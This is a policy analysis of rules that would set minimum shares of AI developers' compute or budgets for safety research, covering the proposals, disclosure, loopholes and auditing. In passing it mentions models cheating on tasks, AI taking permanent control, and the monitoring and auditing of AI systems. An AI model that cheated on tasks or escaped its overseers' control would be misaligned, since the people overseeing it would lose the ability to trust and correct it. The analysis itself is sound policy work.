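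### Evidence on a and b

No one has measured a or b for catastrophic risk. No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't compare how often one occurs at companies with different safety budgets.

The best available evidence concerns only a small part of a, which is the product of β and θ. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments showing that a model's performance rises as a power of the compute used to train it, which supports the exponent β. They did not estimate θ, which describes how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. Instead they let it vary and allow it to be negative, as it might be for products such as self-driving cars, which customers won't buy unless they are safe.

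They found much less research on b, though results on some safety benchmarks also follow a power law in compute. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Ren and colleagues found that about half of safety benchmarks closely track general capability.

Anthropic's experiment with nine agents at least measured safety research directly, but at only one budget, about $18,000 of compute. Estimating b would take results at several budgets, since one point doesn't give a slope. For example, if the agents had closed most of the performance gap for $4,500, the remaining $13,500 would have added little.

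Developers could estimate something close to both exponents by running more experiments like this. To estimate b, a company could give the same safety problem to several teams with different amounts of compute and record how often the resulting models still fail. If the failure rate halves when compute quadruples, b is 0.5 for that problem. To estimate a, it could apply one fixed safety method to models trained with different amounts of compute. If the failure rate doubles when training compute quadruples, a is 0.5. The results would apply to ordinary failures such as cheating on tasks, but the risk of a catastrophe might respond differently to safety work. Gan's list of measurements needed to test his model's predictions includes the rate at which particular safety work reduces hazard.

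Rough estimates of a and b may not settle how large a safety budget should be. If researchers established that a is 0.5 and b is between 0.3 and 0.7, a company that quadrupled its capability research would need between 2.7 and 10 times as much safety work to keep its hazard level the same. The invented company would need between $161 million and $605 million of safety compute, or 2.7 to 9.5 percent of its research compute, compared with 4 percent before.

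## Proposed minimums and disclosure rules

Several proposals set a share for safety without relying on measurements of those exponents. The simplest comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, who called in Science in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. A research and development budget includes salaries as well as chips, but excludes the cost of sales and of serving customers. "Safety and ethical use" is also a broad category, since it could include work on bias or privacy that many lists of safety work omit.

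In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed in August with four options. One would set two minimums as shares of a company's total compute. For example, a company would have to use 70 percent to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, or donate that 25 percent to outside safety nonprofits, leaving 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, so that little harm would follow if companies in effect used it all on capability, and would rise once the rule seemed to be producing safety research.

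Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a company would publish the results and code from research done with compute set aside for safety, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. The rule is meant to avoid disputes over what counts as safety research, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and expects companies to know far more about their own projects than a regulator does. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies may keep their best production code out of experiments they have to publish, which would leave safety researchers studying something less like the real model.

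Anthropic's proposal contains no minimum. Anthropic wants developers to publish how they divide their compute, and its own figure of 6 percent for a week in July is an example of such a disclosure. It also supports laws that make companies publish evaluations of catastrophic risk and summaries of their safety tests, which would reveal findings but not resources.

| Text | Minimum for safety | Denominator | What counts |
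|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors | One third | AI research and development budget | Safety and ethical use |
| AI Futures Project | 5%, rising to about 25% | All compute | Published safety research, or compute donated to safety nonprofits |
| Anthropic's measurements | None | Research compute | Work the company classifies as safety |
| EU code of practice | "Appropriate" resources | None | Staff, money, information and compute for managing large-scale risks |
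| White House accord | None | None | Controls, audits and board oversight |

### A third of what

The one-third minimum proposed by Bengio and his co-authors is 5.6 times Anthropic's 6 percent. Applied to the company's research compute in the first half of 2026, it would have come to about $1.98 billion instead of an estimated $356 million. The comparison is inexact because the proposal covers budgets, while Anthropic's figure is a share of compute.

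The invented company shows how far the two can diverge. It spends $1.5 billion a year on research compute and $300 million on 1,500 research staff at $200,000 each, for a research budget of $1.8 billion. Its safety program spends $60 million on compute and $60 million on salaries. That is 4 percent of research compute, 20 percent of research staff and 6.7 percent of the research budget. A third of the research budget would be $600 million, five times its current safety spending.

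The company couldn't reach the minimum by reassigning people. Even if all 1,500 researchers worked on safety, the share would be only 20 percent if their compute stayed at $60 million. For a developer that spends most of its money on chips, a minimum share of the research budget is mostly a rule about chip spending. For the same reason, Anthropic's share of budget is probably somewhat above 6 percent, which would make the true gap a little less than 5.6-fold.

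Anthropic's safety research used about 4 percent of its total compute. The AI Futures Project's opening minimum of 5 percent would therefore require only a quarter more, provided that Anthropic published all of its safety research. The later minimum of 25 percent would require more than six times the 4 percent. With 70 percent of compute reserved for customers, safety would take 25 of the remaining 30 points, or 83 percent of research compute, so the later minimum is far more demanding than the one-third rule despite its lower number.

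### What companies have signed

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show compliance. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires signatories to give the people responsible for managing systemic risks (large-scale harms specific to the most capable models) resources "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models." These must include staff, money, access to information, and compute. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing those risks.

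A signatory that gave its risk managers no compute would break the code, but the code sets no minimum percentage or sum above zero. The requirement depends on risk rather than company size, so a company that trained a much more dangerous model would have to provide more, even on a flat budget. However, the company makes the first judgment of what is appropriate, and the public may never see the figures. Signatories keep records of their key decisions, which the EU's AI Office can request, but publish only summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports.

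The code is more specific about responsibilities. A large company can satisfy it by making at least one executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, provided that person does not also run research or product development. A signatory that put safety and research under a single executive, as OpenAI did in July 2026, would need someone else in that role. Signing is voluntary, and the code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of complying with the Act.

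Donald Trump signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord doesn't specify compute, staff or money for any layer, so a company could keep its promise with an internal team of five or of 500.

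The accord is also not a law, and it doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and they could add resource figures at those meetings. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force created on October 4 is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, so the report is due by about the start of February 2027.

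### Four kinds of rule at a growing company

Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on compute: $1.35 billion on capability research, $150 million on safety and $1.5 billion on serving customers. Each of the four rules below requires exactly the $150 million it already spends on safety. The table shows each rule's requirement, in millions of dollars, after the company changes.

| Rule | Now | Customer compute quadruples | Capability research quadruples | Both quadruple | Half of capability research moves to customers |
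|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum share:** 5% of all compute | 150 | 387 | 363 | 600 | 150 |
| **Fixed amount:** $150 million a year | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| **Tied amount:** $1 for every $9 of capability research | 150 | 150 | 600 | 600 | 75 |
| **Required functions:** test four models a year ($75 million) and screen customer traffic (5% of the cost of serving it) | 150 | 375 | 150 | 375 | 184 |

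The fixed amount of $150 million does not grow with a company's compute. When both kinds of compute quadruple, it is only 1.3 percent of the total. Any pledge based on a quantity at a given date, like OpenAI's in 2023, has the same problem. The fixed amount is also hard on small developers. The Chinese company MiniMax spent at a rate of about $420 million a year in 2025, and $150 million would have been more than a third of that.

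The tied amount depends on capability research, not on customers. It is equivalent to a minimum share of research compute, since $1 for safety for every $9 for capability research is 10 percent, and $1 for every $2 is one third. The rule suits someone who thinks that danger comes from capability research, but it requires too little if safety has to grow faster than that research to keep the hazard level constant. It also halves the obligation when the company halves its capability research, although the models it has already built still need safety work.

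A minimum share of all compute is a blunt compromise because it rises with both product use and capability research. A company with a booming product and a small research program would have to fund more alignment research than that program calls for. A required list of safety functions has the opposite problem, because its cost grows with the number of customers and models but not with capability research, even if that research quadruples. In practice the tests would get more expensive as models improved, but perhaps not by much. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of the tests that some proposed laws require at around $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a frontier model. A list of functions can therefore set strict quality standards while requiring very little of the budget.

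Growth also weakens the AI Futures Project's combination of minimums. Limiting capability work to 5 percent of compute would immediately cut capability compute at Gan's hypothetical developer to a tenth of its previous amount. But the developer's total compute doubles every six months, so capability compute would return to that amount in about 20 months without exceeding the limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant percentage provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when that time is least valuable. It recommends that governments measure capability directly and adjust the percentages as they learn, which would require auditors to see tests of unreleased models.

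### Meeting a rule on paper

Relabelling other research as safety is the easiest way around a minimum share. The invented company spends $120 million on safety and needs to spend $600 million to reach a third of its research budget. If it reclassified 29 percent of its other research as safety, it would comply without running any new experiments. Some of that work could reasonably count as safety, such as Anthropic's repair of its flawed training tasks, and a company under pressure to reach a number would count every hour of it.

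A company can also comply by doing real safety research that it chooses mainly to improve capability. The AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25 percent of compute to safety would advance capability as much as using another 5 percent directly for capability work. In its example, that doubles the effective capability allocation from 5 to 10 percent. Publishing the research reduces this benefit but doesn't eliminate it, because the company that ran the experiments understands them first and can build on them before its rivals can.

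Companies could also meet a minimum by moving spending or staff between legal entities. If the invented company moved $1 billion of capability research into a sister company that the rule doesn't cover, its $60 million of safety compute would rise from 4 percent of its spending to 12 percent of the remaining $500 million, although nobody had changed what they work on. Similarly, a developer owned by a larger group could transfer the parent's security engineers to its own staff just before a count, which would raise its reported headcount without any new hiring by the group.

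The boundary matters as much for the customer minimum. Epoch AI estimates that counting cloud partners' machines would add about a quarter to OpenAI's or Anthropic's total compute. A developer that uses 45 percent of its own compute to serve customers could then report 56 percent by adding the partners' machines to both its customer compute and its total. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover the whole corporate group and say in advance whether partners' machines count. The AI Futures Project raises a related problem: an outside customer could generate training data with the model and sell it back to the developer, so that capability work would look like customer service. It proposes that companies agree not to buy such data or train on customers' data.

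Fixed amounts and lists of functions also have loopholes. A company could meet a dollar target by paying an affiliate an inflated price for chips, or by counting money it had already planned to spend. It could satisfy a list by naming someone for every function without giving those people time or authority. The EU code is meant to close this gap with provisions for appropriate resources as well as named responsibilities.

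### What an auditor would need to see

To check a compute minimum, an auditor would need an inventory of every chip the company owns, rents or uses through a partner, including those held by affiliates. The auditor would also need the scheduling logs, which record the jobs run on those chips, and the company's rule for sorting jobs into categories, with a dated list of changes to that rule. Logs for a whole year would be much better than a snapshot, because a company that knew the date of the count could run its safety jobs that week.

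Some of the categories are easy to check. Gan cites earlier findings that cloud providers can tell whether a workload is training or inference, and that chip monitoring can verify rules on large training runs. To tell safety research from capability research, though, the auditor would have to read code and results, which could be done for a sample of jobs. If 5 percent of the jobs labelled as safety were really capability research, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time. The sample should favor large jobs, since one mislabelled training run can use more compute than hundreds of small experiments.

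The AI Futures Project wants third-party or government auditors to have roughly the access of a trusted employee. It thinks staff interviews, backed by whistleblower protections, might be sufficient if penalties are harsh enough. It also suggests using AI systems for part of the auditing, because a company can shut them down and wipe their memories afterward so they can't carry its secrets to a competitor.

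Outside assessors have already started work inside some developers, but they are reportedly examining models and monitoring. The auditors in the White House accord similarly have to check whether controls work as intended, so a company could pass with excellent controls and a tiny research program. In Europe, the AI Office would need more people to do any of this. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the European Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

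### What publication could cost a company

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says outsiders' evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." Companies have commercial reasons to keep it that way. A detailed split of compute would show rivals how much a developer was committing to its next model and perhaps when it planned to train it. Even if a developer published only the percentage of compute used for safety, competitors who knew that safety projects used a steady amount could tell from a sudden drop in that share that a large training run had started.

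The first company to publish also risks its reputation. Anyone can now compare Anthropic's 6 percent with a one-third minimum, but not the share of a developer that has published nothing, which may be lower. The AI Futures Project thinks companies are unlikely to share such information voluntarily, because doing so is not in their competitive interest, and suggests that governments encourage or require it.

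A legal requirement would remove the disadvantage of disclosing first, since all companies would publish at once. Delaying publication would remove much of the remaining disadvantage. A second-quarter figure released in December would be of little use to a rival planning its next training run but would still let researchers follow the trend. Regulators could also see exact amounts in confidence while the public saw rounded percentages. This would protect the company, but the public would have to trust the regulator.

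### Objections and replies

Neither the one-third figure nor the 25 percent figure comes from evidence about risk, which is a fair criticism. Supporters can answer that every company already chooses its share without such evidence, and that a company with rivals has reasons to choose a low one. The proposal to start at 5 percent and adjust is easier to defend on this point than a flat third, because a mistake at 5 percent costs little money.

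Another worry is that safety researchers couldn't use so much compute well. A quarter of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 was about $2.2 billion, or $4.5 billion a year. The Astral Codex Ten estimate puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known nonprofits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million, so donating the compute to groups of that size would give them far more than they could use. Monitoring AI agents at work and having agents do safety research could both use much more, but a rule limited to published research might exclude the monitoring. The worry is a strong reason to raise a minimum slowly, but it doesn't do much to justify having no minimum, since Anthropic is already using about 4 percent.

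American companies also fear losing ground to China, though a safety minimum would slow their model development only if it took compute from capability research. The AI Futures Project accepts the slowdown. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped entirely, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. But the group advocates slowing down, and a permanent rule would last much longer than a year.

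The objection the AI Futures Project takes most seriously is that compute shares are a poor measure of risk. Once regulators have had time to prepare, it would prefer that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and hold it below a ceiling, perhaps about 1 percent a month for a catastrophe as severe as AI taking permanent control. Companies would then have a reason to pay for whatever reduced danger most, including safer but less efficient models, which a compute share doesn't reward. But the Project also worries that companies would press assessors for low numbers, or that a hostile government would use high ones to punish companies it disliked. A required percentage of compute applies equally to every company, and cheating on it leaves records. Risk estimates are harder to check, since two competent assessors could put the same company's monthly risk at 0.5 percent and 2 percent,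 and neither could prove the other was biased.
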